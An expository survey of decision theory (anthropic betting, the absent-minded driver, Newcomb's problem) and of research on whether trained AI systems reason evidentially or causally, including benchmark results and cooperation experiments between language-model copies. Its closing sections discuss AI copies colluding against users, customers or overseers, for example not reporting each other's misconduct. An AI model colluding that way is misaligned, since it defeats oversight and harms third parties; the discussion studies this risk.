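Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, looks for the right decision without first settling what Beauty should believe. An agent following *anthropic decision theory* uses the ordinary probability of each world, such as 1/2 for each side of the coin, and treats its choice as linked to those of other agents who would accept the same link. Armstrong calls the link "self-confirming" because agents who all believe their decisions are linked, and act on that belief, make it true. The agents need not be identical.

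The resulting choice depends on what the agent values. Suppose that at each awakening Beauty can buy a coupon that pays 1 after tails. If she cares about her total winnings, buying at price p is worthwhile if:

0.5 × 2 × (1 − p) > 0.5 × p

If Beauty cares about her total winnings, she pays up to 2/3 for the bet, as a thirder following CDT would. If she cares about her average winnings per awakening, the factor of 2 from betting twice disappears and she pays only up to 1/2. Two Beauties who agree about every fact can therefore bet differently, one like a thirder and the other like a halfer, because they value their winnings differently.

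Armstrong describes the theory as closer to EDT than to CDT, though with different foundations, and as a special case of updateless and functional decision theory. An agent that follows it avoids Conitzer's trap because it still counts the sequences that are inconsistent with the room it is in. The theory also inherits the difficulty of explaining why an agent should care about possibilities it knows are not real.

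### Which pairings permit the best policy

Avoiding a sure loss is a weak requirement, since an agent that never bets meets it. A stronger requirement is that an agent follow the policy that is *ex ante optimal*, meaning best as judged before the situation begins.

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein studied this in 1997 with the case of an absent-minded driver. The driver will pass two exits that look the same, and at the second will not remember having passed the first. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If the driver continues with probability q at each exit, the expected value is:

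4q(1 − q) + q² = 4q − 3q²

The best policy is to continue with probability q = 2/3, which has an expected value of about 1.33. A causal thirder who plans to follow it expects one visit to the first exit and 2/3 of a visit to the second, so at an exit their credences in being at the first and second are 3/5 and 2/5. Continuing is then worth (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 1.6, and leaving is also worth (2/5) × 4 = 1.6, so the driver has no reason to change the plan. An evidential double halfer also chooses 2/3, because reaching an exit is certain and therefore gives the driver no new evidence. But an evidential thirder gives extra weight to journeys with two visits and continues only about 53% of the time, for an expected value of about 1.28.

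The causal thirder's success is an instance of a general theorem that a causal thirder never judges another act better than the one the best policy recommends. If an agent takes an act slightly more often in some situation, its expected utility changes by the sum of the effects at each visit to that situation. A thirder's credences weight the visits in exactly this way. So if a causal thirder judged another act better than the one its policy recommends, a small shift towards that act would raise the policy's value, and the policy would not have been the best one.

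The argument also covers programs that receive different observations at different times, provided they have no memory and choose using only the present observation. The expected number of decisions must be finite, and any predictor must be modeled as running a copy of the agent.

The theorem does not guarantee that every policy acceptable to a causal thirder is a good one. Suppose the driver gets 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving past both. The best policy is never to leave. But a causal thirder who plans always to leave is sure of being at the first exit and expects that continuing would mean leaving at the second for 0, so this driver leaves and gets 1. An evidential driver treats continuing now as evidence of continuing at both exits, and so continues and gets 2. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer shows that this problem doesn't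 arise for a causal thirder if the payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each decision.

Oesterheld and Conitzer ranked the three standards by strictness in 2022. As Tewolde and colleagues restate their result, every ex ante optimal policy is acceptable to an evidential double halfer, and every policy acceptable to an evidential double halfer is acceptable to a causal thirder, but neither converse holds. The result applies to a single decision-maker who knows the structure of the problem and can randomise, and whose choice is evidence only about decisions made with exactly the same information.

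Because of this last condition, an evidential double halfer can still fail to switch to a better plan. Suppose an agent wakes once in a white room and once in a black one, each with a button. It gets 2 if it presses both buttons, 1 if it presses neither and 0 if it presses only one. If it plans to press neither and treats its choice in the black room as fixed, pressing the white button looks worse because its payoff would fall from 1 to 0. It could avoid this by taking its choice in one room as evidence about its choice in the other, but the same assumption exposed Beauty to Conitzer's bets. Choosing the whole policy in advance avoids both problems.

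Tewolde and colleagues show that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. They also prove related hardness results for evidential double halfers. The policies acceptable to a causal thirder are exactly those that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a maximum. A program can therefore search for them by improving a policy in small steps, though it may stop at a poor one.

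### Predictors as simulators

These theorems assume that decisions depend on each other only through exact copies. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask how far the approach extends to predictors and imperfect copies.

Neal, among others, used the idea that an agent facing Newcomb's problem might itself be the predictor's simulation. If the agent assigns this a probability of 0.5, one-boxing has a 0.5 chance of causing the predictor to add $1,000,000 and a 0.5 chance of costing $1,000. A causal agent that cares about the real agent's winnings therefore expects one-boxing to yield $499,500 more than two-boxing.

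The agent's self-locating credence matters more if the predictor is only 75% accurate. Cooper and colleagues model the predictor as tossing a coin. After heads, she fills the box at random, and after tails, she simulates the agent and predicts correctly. A halfer thinks it is the simulation with probability 1/4, and a thirder with probability 1/3. With a million dollars at stake, both take one box. If the full box holds only $2,500, one-boxing is still the better policy, worth $1,875 on average against $1,625 for two-boxing. A causal thirder values one-boxing at (1/3) × 2,500 − (2/3) × 1,000, or about $167 more than two-boxing, and takes one box. A causal halfer values it at (1/4) × 2,500 − (3/4) × 1,000, or $125 less than two-boxing, and takes both.

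Cooper and colleagues prove that the method works whenever each predictor or imperfect copy behaves as if it drew a fixed number of independent samples of the agent's acts and applied some rule to them. In these cases, a causal thirder that counts the samples as copies of itself accepts every ex ante optimal policy. For other cases, they either use a series of such models to approximate how the predictor's or copy's behavior depends on the agent's policy, which requires the dependence to be continuous, or assign credences directly, which requires it to be differentiable.

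One of their examples shows how little acceptability can guarantee. Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who must decide twice without remembering the first decision and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The chance that Theodora cooperates on each occasion rises from 1/6 if Dorothea always defects to 5/6 if Dorothea always cooperates. Dorothea can model her twin as simulating her three times before each decision and usually following the majority, so she gives a probability of 6/7 to being one of the six simulations. Three policies are then acceptable to her as a causal thirder:

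| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last is the best policy available, but the middle one is the worst.

The method fails in some cases where a tiny change in the agent's policy can produce a sudden jump in another party's behaviour, because no reasonable credences would make a causal agent accept the best policy. It also requires everyone's acts to be independent draws once their policies are fixed, so it doesn't cover a predictor who foresees each random draw. "Best" here means best by evidential standards, conditional on the agent having the policy. If a predictor works from the agent's DNA at birth, one-boxing is best by that standard, but a causal agent would not want to commit itself to one-boxing at any later time.

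A causal theorist can reach many of the conclusions that make EDT attractive, but only by accepting an unusual belief. A predictor may use statistics or a rough psychological theory, neither of which involves anything like a conscious copy of the agent. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is sure to act as it does. Someone who finds that hard to accept may think it simpler to treat the act as evidence, as EDT does.

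### Acting as though the world were crowded

A common objection to thirding is that it makes people too confident that the universe is full of observers. Suppose two theories of physics fit the data equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers in our position. A thirder is almost certain of the more populous theory before anyone does an experiment. An evidential halfer keeps its credence at 1/2, but if it cares about the total winnings of all its copies, it will bet like the thirder. It will risk nearly $1 trillion to win $1 on the populous theory, because a trillion times as many copies win if that theory is true as lose if it is false.

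The two theories need not start out equally likely. Suppose an agent assigns a 1% chance to a million copies of it facing the same choice, and a 99% chance to being alone. An evidential agent with these values would risk about 10,100 to win 1 on a bet that the copies exist. Critics can fairly say that EDT makes such an agent act as if the copies existed.

Defenders can reply that the agent has a large stake in the possibility that the copies exist, but still assigns it a probability of only 1%. The effect also depends on the agent's values, as in Armstrong's coupon example, and disappears if the agent cares about average winnings. If the agent cares about total winnings, the bet is also the best policy judged in advance, so the objection applies equally to updateless agents. The objection is most troubling when a very small chance of a vast number of copies outweighs everything else.

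The argument from double counting is open to a similar objection, because it also assumes that there are many copies of the agent. If only one agent consults the instrument, an updating evidential agent correctly accepts losses only up to 99. But even a small chance of copies brings the problem back. With a 1% chance of a million copies, the agent would accept losses of up to about 9,700.

Combining EDT with thirding has a stranger result, because the agent can raise the probability it assigns to good news by planning to copy itself if the news is good. Suppose it can pay $10 for a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100, and cares only about how much money a charity receives. It plans to buy the ticket and, if it wins, to make 1,000 copies of itself in exactly its present state of mind. Under this plan, most of the agents it expects to be in its position exist only because the ticket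 won. It therefore assigns winning a probability of about 0.91, expects about $91 in winnings and buys the ticket. A double halfer still assigns winning a probability of 0.01 and doesn't buy it.

### Whether an agent inside the situation should care

Beauty in the white room might ask why it matters that her policy looked bad on Sunday, since the Sunday average includes a sequence of rooms that she now knows did not occur. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* argues that a halfer's vulnerability to Dutch books does not show that she is irrational. An evidentialist can argue similarly about the coloured rooms, because each purchase was good given what Beauty knew at the time.

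Conitzer replies that the bookmaker knows no more than Beauty, who could hear his entire plan in advance and would still buy every ticket. She also ends up 2 poorer in whichever world is actual, so the loss is not merely hypothetical. The sure loss shows that her Sunday and Monday standards conflict, but a further argument is needed to show which one she should abandon. Buying in the white room was not necessarily the mistake, because once she has the Sunday ticket, refusing the others would leave her 20 poorer if the colours turned out to be opposite.

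Sometimes the conflict comes from a change in whom the agent cares about. Suppose someone splits an agent into copies A and B and gives each a button. A's button takes $1 from A and gives B $2, while B's button does nothing. Before either copy learns its letter, pressing is worth $0.50 on average to each, so both want to press. Once A sees its letter, it has a reason to press only if it cares about B. If A is selfish and refuses, it has made no error about probabilities, though both copies would have welcomed a binding agreement to press before learning their letters.

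The instrument case is harder to dismiss this way, because the copies all care about the same total. Suppose they face 1,000 independent questions, half of the hypotheses are true, and x is 1,000. Copies that bet on every "yes" win 495N and lose 5,000N. These are real losses to agents whose winnings each copy wants to increase. An evidential agent could avoid them by treating its choice as evidence about its copies' bets on all 1,000 questions, since its reading on one question barely changes the expected total. With a single question, there are no bets on other questions to consider. Whether the agent should then refuse to bet depends, as in counterfactual mugging, on whether it should give weight to an outcome that its evidence has made unlikely or ruled out.

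## Whether trained AI systems choose evidentially

An AI system usually acquires its way of choosing through training, rather than from a decision theory its developers programmed in. Whether it ends up resembling an evidential or a causal agent depends on what the training compares and how the reward is calculated.

### Learning from past rewards

A simple reinforcement learner repeats a task many times, records the reward that follows each act, and comes to favour the acts with the highest average reward. This average estimates the expected reward given the act, which is the quantity an evidential agent maximises. The learner doesn't need a model of why the reward followed. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is reliable, one-boxing pays far more on average, so the learner comes to take one box. In an early experiment, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen ran standard learning algorithms on Newcomb's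 problem and the prisoner's dilemma (*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2016). The algorithms ended up making the choice that maximises expected utility.

The resemblance to EDT breaks down when the predictor knows the learner's habits but cannot foresee each act. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, think this case is more realistic for AI, because a program can randomise its acts while its source code reveals the probabilities. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 with probability p, where p is the learner's own probability of taking one box, and the transparent box holds 5. The average rewards are:

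One box: 10p

Both boxes: 10p + 5

Whatever p is, two-boxing yields 5 more reward than one-boxing, so the learner does it more often. As p falls, the average reward for each choice falls too. The learner ends up taking both boxes for a reward of 5, although an agent that always took one box would get 10. Demski's logical-inductor agent also ended up two-boxing, because it could predict itself. This learner makes no predictions about itself, but all its recent rewards came from roughly the same policy, which has the same effect.

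Records that mix several policies can instead favour one-boxing. Suppose the learner spent half its time with p at 0.9 and half with p at 0.1. One-boxing, which it did mostly when p was 0.9, averaged 8.2, while two-boxing, which it did mostly when p was 0.1, averaged 6.8. A learner that pooled all these records would favour one-boxing until records from a single policy outweighed the rest.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner estimates the value of each act and settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, provided that the learner's estimates become accurate and it almost always takes the act with the highest estimate. A ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment responds smoothly to changes in the learner's policy, but it may perform poorly. Suppose the learner and another player use the same policy, and the learner gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and otherwise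 nothing. Always choosing B is ratifiable, so the learner can get stuck with 1 when it could have had 2.

The result assumes that the learner never stops exploring. A learner that stops can keep one-boxing indefinitely, because it never collects the evidence that two-boxing would yield 5 more.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death waits in the one where he predicts the traveller will go. The best policy is to toss a fair coin. A learner that nearly always takes the act with the highest estimated value can't do this, so it keeps switching between the cities. One that chooses more randomly when its estimates are close can learn such a mixture if its randomness fades slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues prove that even this learner never settles in a problem they constructed with three acts. In simulations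 of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that followed the learner's own policy, where the penalty for losing was ten times the reward for winning, learners drifted from one act to another in ever longer cycles.

Self-driving cars may face a mild version of the problem. If a car alternates at random between careful and aggressive driving, other drivers can't tell which to expect, and careful driving looks safer and only slightly slower. Once a whole fleet has a reputation for caution, people start to cut in front of it. Comparing the two driving styles didn't reveal this effect because the fleet's reputation was held fixed.

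A learner can avoid this problem by assigning values to whole policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier results in which such learners converge on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among the policies considered. In the example above, the learner would compare a value of 10 for always taking one box with 5 for always taking both. So reinforcement learning has no built-in decision theory, and how a learner chooses depends largely on whether it gives credit to acts or to policies.

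### How the overseer works out the reward

The rewards may also depend on a decision theory. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent that tries only to get a high score from an overseer, who scores each act by how much good she thinks it did. She can calculate this using EDT or CDT. The agent uses its own decision theory to choose the act that will get the best score.

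Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time. If the overseer sees how much money the agent made, the score she gives depends only on that amount, so her own decision theory makes no difference. In that case, an evidential agent takes one box and a causal agent takes both.

Now suppose the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. An evidential overseer gives a score of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. The agent's choice directly causes its score, so even a causal agent takes one box. A causal overseer gives 1,000 more for taking both boxes than for taking one, so even an evidential agent takes both.

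| What the overseer sees | Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money | EDT | either | one box |
| The money | CDT | either | both boxes |
| Only the choice | either | EDT | one box |
| Only the choice | either | CDT | both boxes |

A causal overseer who sees only the choice agrees that an agent which took one box has probably made more money, so an accurate score would be higher for one-boxing. But accurate scores would teach the agent to one-box, which she considers the wrong choice. To teach it to two-box, she has to give scores that she knows are inaccurate.

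Oesterheld concludes that developers who want the overseer's judgement to prevail should have her assign the reward before she observes any results. This makes the reward less accurate and may slow learning. Training a language model on ratings of its answers is close to this arrangement, while training a model on points it wins in a game is closer to the arrangement where the overseer sees the money. Real training often mixes the two, and then both theories matter. The analysis covers only a single decision by an agent that already has accurate beliefs, and excludes copies whose choices are linked only by their shared code.

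### Asking language models about Newcomb's problem

In 2024 Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and others released a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems, now called DTBench. Its *capability* questions test whether a model understands the problems and what each theory recommends. One such question asks whether someone about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes should put on a sleep mask. Its *attitude* questions ask what the model itself favours where the theories disagree, for example whether to cooperate with an exact copy that chooses second without seeing the first choice. For 130 of the attitude questions, researchers can score an answer as agreeing with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither.

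In the dataset's original paper, models that did better on the capability questions also tended to give more evidential answers to the attitude questions. Anthropic found the same pattern when it tested Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, and the decision theory section of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports it again. Across models from many developers, the correlation between capability and non-causal answers is now about 0.8. It is 0.97 among Anthropic's models and about 0.55 among OpenAI's.

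More capable models may favour EDT because better reasoners find it more convincing, but there are other explanations. All models might share a bias towards EDT, with the more capable ones better at working out which answer expresses it. However, in the dataset paper's analysis, general capability still predicted a model's attitude even after accounting for how well it understood the particular scenario. Newer models may also have read more text from LessWrong, where one-boxing is popular, or have learned from the outputs of other models that had. The very high correlation within one company's models fits an explanation based on training data at least as well as one based on insight.

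A high "EDT" score doesn't show that a model favours EDT in particular, because few of the questions separate EDT from functional decision theory (FDT) or updateless decision theory. When researchers asked models directly which theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100.

Some questions also measure things other than a model's preference between decision theories. In a comment under *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Cooper gives the example of a question in which an AI assistant notices that a user's program will produce an agent more in line with CDT than with EDT. When asked whether the assistant must warn the user, Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. This counts as a causal answer, but a model that favours EDT could easily answer "no" too, because it thinks an assistant has no duty to raise the matter.

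### Training that makes a model more causal

Training on games between copies can push a model towards CDT, as Bell and colleagues' result would suggest. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment on Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model. The researchers wrote 32 prisoner's dilemmas in which the other player was another instance of the same model reading the same text. In one, two market stalls each chose whether to hold or slash their price. Each instance got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1.

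The model produced 16 answers to each dilemma, and the researchers scored each answer by its average result against the other 15. They then reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average. If 12 of the 16 answers cooperate, each cooperator scores about 0.47, each defector scores 1.6, and the average is 0.75, so training makes defection more common. But with these payoffs, the average score always equals the share of answers that cooperate, so each step towards defection lowers the score the model can expect next time.

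After 70 training steps, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct theory when asked in the abstract. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers changed from fitting only EDT to fitting only CDT, and 2 changed in the other direction. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against a twin, the model answered "yes" in 18 of 20 attempts, up from none of 20 before training.

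This supports the worry behind the *Acausal safety* project that developers might push systems towards CDT without noticing. It doesn't show how strong the effect is in ordinary training, where systems rarely face exact copies in such clear-cut dilemmas. The researchers chose a design that would produce the effect with little effort, and they think other training might easily override it. Released models have so far trended towards EDT.

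### Telling models how similar they are

Many AI agents will meet others that resemble them without being exact copies. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tested how language models respond to information about similarity. They told each model how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They defined this as how similarly the two reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. They also told the model that each player was trying to maximise its own points and that the other player had the same information. The model then gave a probability for each act.

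The main game was the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. Kundu and colleagues collected ten answers from each of nine models at each level of similarity:

| Model | Similarity not mentioned | As the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | defect almost every time | defect at 0%, then cooperate fully from a point between 60% and 80% |
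| Claude Haiku 4.5 | defects almost every time | cooperates 70% of the time at 80% similarity, then falls back to 0% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | defects almost every time | always defects |
| GPT-4o | mixes the two acts | mixes the two acts, cooperating slightly more |

An evidential agent could interpret a similarity of s as the probability that the other player copies its decision, and assume that the other player otherwise chooses independently. Cooperating then has a higher expected payoff than defecting whenever s is above 50%. Several models worked out this threshold in their written reasoning. At 80% similarity, Claude Haiku 4.5 instead treated the figure as the probability that both players make the same choice, which gives expected payoffs of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. On that interpretation, the threshold is 75%. A switch from defecting to cooperating between 60% and 80%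 is therefore roughly what one would expect from evidential reasoners who interpret the number in different ways.

The models also responded to changes in the payoffs as this reasoning predicts. Multiplying all payoffs by 3 or 10 made little difference. When Kundu and colleagues added 3 or 7 points to what each player gains from the other's cooperation, the predicted threshold fell to 20% or 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then began to cooperate almost fully somewhere between 10% and 30%. Gemini switched more sharply when set to reason for longer.

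Another language model checked the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Nearly all of the reasoning appealed to the player's own payoff and very little to the players' total welfare, so the models don't seem to cooperate out of kindness. Superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning. GPT 5.4 mini instead used similarity to argue for defection, arguing that a player that reasons the same way will also see that defecting is better whatever the other does.

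Cooperation was less reliable in the four other games, which Kundu and colleagues ran on five of the models. In a three-player game, each player could pay 1 into a common pool that grew by half before the players shared it equally. Only Gemini contributed at high rates, from 60% similarity upwards, although evidential reasoning again gives a threshold of 50%. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped contributing altogether. In a pricing game, two sellers each chose a price from 2 to 5 and could gain by slightly undercutting the other. Gemini and DeepSeek mostly followed their earlier pattern, except that DeepSeek usually undercut at 100% similarity.

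In the stag hunt, most models already cooperated without any information about similarity, and a low similarity score made them cooperate less. In the game of chicken, the models usually swerved, and nearly any score made them swerve more. But at 0% similarity Gemma always drove straight, apparently on the assumption that its complete opposite would swerve.

Small changes in wording had large effects. When the instructions gave the same information as a percentage of *difference*, Claude always defected, and Gemma cooperated only with a player that was 0% different. Gemini, Grok and Qwen often cooperated when told only that someone had calculated a similarity score but that it wasn't available.

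### Where the similarity score comes from

A similarity score is useful only if it measures something relevant to the game. Kundu and colleagues therefore told the models that the score came from one of ten tests. Seven were existing benchmarks on subjects such as expert knowledge, moral dilemmas, personality, career interests and Newcomb-like problems. One used answers to the similarity game itself, and two used only random coin tosses or die rolls. The source made little difference. Gemini and Claude treated matching coin tosses as a reason to cooperate. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised the random scores as noise, but when the sequences matched perfectly, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

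Kundu and colleagues then calculated real scores for pairs of models, using 150 questions from each of four benchmarks. One method counted how often the two models gave the same answer. The other asked one model to read the other's answers and reasoning and judge how similar they were. The models then played the prisoner's dilemma knowing only the score. Mutual defection pays 1 and mutual cooperation pays 2, and the average payoffs were:

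| Basis of the score | Matching answers | One model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert exam | 1.02 | 1.62 |

On the expert exam, the models' answers seldom matched, and models that were shown how seldom defected almost every time. Yet models that read each other's reasoning on the same exam judged themselves very similar and mostly cooperated. Cooperation based on such judgements is fragile, because a player that writes in a similar style may still choose differently.

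### What a model's answers show

A model that recommends one-boxing might be stating a considered view, repeating an argument it has read, or revealing how it would act if something were at stake, and these can differ. In one informal test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes by default but took one when told to disregard the consensus among philosophers, so its default answer may have been a report of expert opinion. When Kimi, before its extra training, was deciding whether to cooperate with its copy, it noted that many puzzles of this kind are designed to elicit cooperation. A model that cooperates because it recognises the puzzle might not do so when the same kind of choice arises during a long task without being labelled a prisoner's dilemma.

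Changing the payoffs is a better test than asking for an opinion, since a memorised slogan such as "cooperate with your copy" doesn't include a payoff threshold. By this standard, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma were doing more than repeating a conclusion. But they may have been repeating a method from their training data, and their responses to coin tosses and changes of wording suggest that they apply it without checking whether it fits. In the Kimi experiment, training only the behaviour also changed the stated views, which suggests that the two are at least connected.

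None of these tests can easily distinguish an evidential agent from a functional one, since both cooperate with a close copy. But when copies randomise separately and know their own probabilities, only the functional agent cooperates. An experimenter could therefore tell a model how often it cooperates in this exact situation, and then ask it to choose.

### Whether copies should cooperate

Kundu and colleagues see similarity as a promising way for AI agents with different users to avoid outcomes that are bad for all of them. Cooperation based on similarity requires no contract, repeated contact or outside enforcement. They also warn that similar agents might collude against users or third parties, and that agents that reason alike may all fail at once, for example in financial markets. Someone could also manipulate an agent by inventing a high similarity score.

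Cooperation between agents can harm third parties. In the pricing games, when two sellers cooperate by keeping their prices high, their customers pay more. The same is true of the market stalls in Kimi's training, where holding the price counted as the cooperative answer. A disposition that helps two negotiating agents avoid a wasteful conflict would also help them form a cartel.

Safety researchers worry most about oversight. If a developer rewards two copies of a model for reporting each other's misconduct, and the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, the developer wants both copies to defect by reporting each other. Someone who shares MacDermott and colleagues' worry about collusion might prefer a model like GPT 5.4 mini, which defected no matter how similar the other player was.

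But causal reasoning gives only limited protection against collusion. Causal agents can still collude if they meet repeatedly, care about their reputations or can make binding agreements. Training a model to defect against its copies may also change how it reasons elsewhere, as it did with Kimi, and make it worse at avoiding conflicts that nobody wants. The case for causal reasoning is therefore stronger if AI systems will mostly check one another than if they will mostly negotiate on behalf of different people.

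## How to judge between decision theories, and how to act while unsure

A developer who can train a system towards one decision theory or another needs a way to tell which is better. Most arguments so far have tested either whether a theory leaves its followers poorer than they could have been, as in XOR blackmail, or whether it recommends something that seems plainly wrong, such as defecting against an exact copy. Researchers disagree about how much either test shows, and much of the dispute over EDT stems from that disagreement.

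### Richer agents and fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares measure a theory by "utility achieved", the average utility its followers would get if they faced a problem repeatedly. By this measure, an agent facing Newcomb's problem and then the smoking lesion does best if it takes one box and smokes. FDT recommends both, which Yudkowsky and Soares count in its favour. Evidentialists often apply the test to Newcomb's problem alone. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price do so in an argument that Weatherson criticises in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024).

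Nobody can apply the test to every possible problem, because someone can always design a problem to defeat a given theory. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor who rewards only agents that always pick the alphabetically first option. Those agents would get rich, but this wouldn't make alphabetical order a good guide to action. Causal theorists such as James Joyce similarly say that one-boxers get rich because the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality.

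Yudkowsky and Soares therefore restrict the test to "fair" problems, in which the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on how it behaves in the problem at hand. The alphabetical predictor's problem is unfair because she looks at how agents decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor looks only at what they will do, so a causal agent could get the million by being predictably willing to take one box. Yudkowsky and Soares add that calling one-boxing irrational assumes the point in dispute. They are right, but a causal theorist can reply that treating the million as proof of a good choice assumes that one-boxing is rational.

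Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the definition also has a gap. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. An FDT agent always loses this game, but a causal agent may win. The outcome depends only on acts, so the definition counts the game as fair, yet it seems unfair to FDT. A fairer test would have the causal agent play against a copy of itself, but nobody has a general method for turning a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

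### When to start counting

Even in fair problems, the ranking of the theories depends on the moment from which one measures. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares testing a decision theory to testing a drug, where the experimenter must decide what to vary and what to hold fixed. Take Newcomb's problem in its usual form and in the form where both boxes are transparent, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Compare agents that always take one box with agents that always take both:

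| What the test compares | Opaque box | Both boxes transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Acts, with the prediction held fixed | both boxes, by $1,000 | both boxes, by $1,000 |
| Acts, among agents that have seen the same things | one box, by $979,000 | both boxes, by $1,000 |
| Whole theories, from before the prediction | one box, by $979,000 | one box, by $979,000 |

The rows match what CDT, ordinary EDT and updateless theories such as FDT recommend. So if an evidentialist asks causal theorists why they aren't rich, updateless agents can ask the evidentialist the same question when the boxes are transparent.

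Greene prefers the last test and, following the economist Thomas Schelling, would judge a rule by its results instead of deriving it from axioms. Schelling asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if a partner in another room named the same side. Choosing at random wins half the time. Most people say "heads" and so do much better, although no standard axiom favours heads. Greene also points out that one can prefer the last test without giving up causal reasoning, because using a one-boxing theory causes the predictor to fill the box.

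Causal theorists can accept all the figures in the table and still doubt that the last row measures rational choice. Schwarz points out that once an agent has bound itself to one-boxing, it is carrying out a plan and no longer making a decision.

Measuring results from the beginning can also be expensive for the agent that has to act. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the computer virus case, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000 once the program is running. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09% of the time. Refusers then lose $900 on average and payers lose $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses, even after it has received the demand and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost it $1,000,000.

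Weatherson has a game in which evidential agents do worse than some causal ones. A player sees a coin toss and then announces "Up" or "Down". A demon has not seen the coin, but has reliably predicted the player's plan. He hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. The player receives:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, says Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, says Down | 0 | 0 |
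| Tails, says Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, says Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, any sensible player says Up. After tails, an evidential player assumes that the demon has predicted its plan. If the plan is to always say Up, the demon learns nothing and guesses at random, so Up is worth 34. If the plan is to say Down after tails, the demon can tell how the coin landed, so Down is worth 44. The evidential player therefore says Down after tails and averages 42 over many games. A causal theory that Dmitri Gallow developed recommends Up after tails as well. The demon has to guess at random against players who follow it, and they average 127, mainly because they often win 400 after heads.

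If the prize were below 60 instead of 400, the evidential player would have the higher average. But that prize is available only after heads, when the two theories give the same advice. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists cannot consistently use the argument from riches, because it sometimes favours their theory and sometimes a rival, for reasons irrelevant to the choice on which the two disagree. An evidentialist who chose a whole policy before the toss would always say Up and would also average 127. The argument from riches therefore suits updateless EDT much better than ordinary EDT, and Weatherson leaves open whether theorists such as Levinstein and Soares may use the argument.

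### What it means to perform better

Updateless agents choose their policies in advance, so they do best when someone measures performance in advance. CDT likewise does best by a test that holds the prediction fixed. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue in *Winning isn't enough* that this problem is general, because judging which theory performs better under uncertainty already requires a way to evaluate choices under uncertainty, and the theories disagree about how to do that.

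Clifton and DiGiovanni consider several ways to make "winning" precise. One is that an agent never chooses a series of acts that is certain to turn out worse than some alternative. They accept this requirement but find that it rules out very little, because an agent can avoid sure losses with almost any starting probabilities, and even without precise probabilities.

Winning could instead mean doing well in the long run, which is how researchers judge logical inductors. Long-run guarantees assume that the agent sees how its choices turn out and can always try again. Neither assumption holds for someone who wants to prevent an irreversible catastrophe. A good past record supports a method only if whatever made the method work is still present, and arguing for that from past success alone would be circular. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that people must also rely on principles they find compelling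 in themselves, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses.

Some readers thought the post was attacking a view nobody holds. One commenter knew of no one who believed that avoiding sure losses is enough to determine what to do. Another defended talk of winning in Newcomb's problem, arguing that a choice can prevent the situation in which the agent would make it, and that a simple payoff table leaves this out. This is a good objection to some payoff tables, but updateless and ordinary theories disagree about whether an agent looking at two full boxes should care about this possibility.

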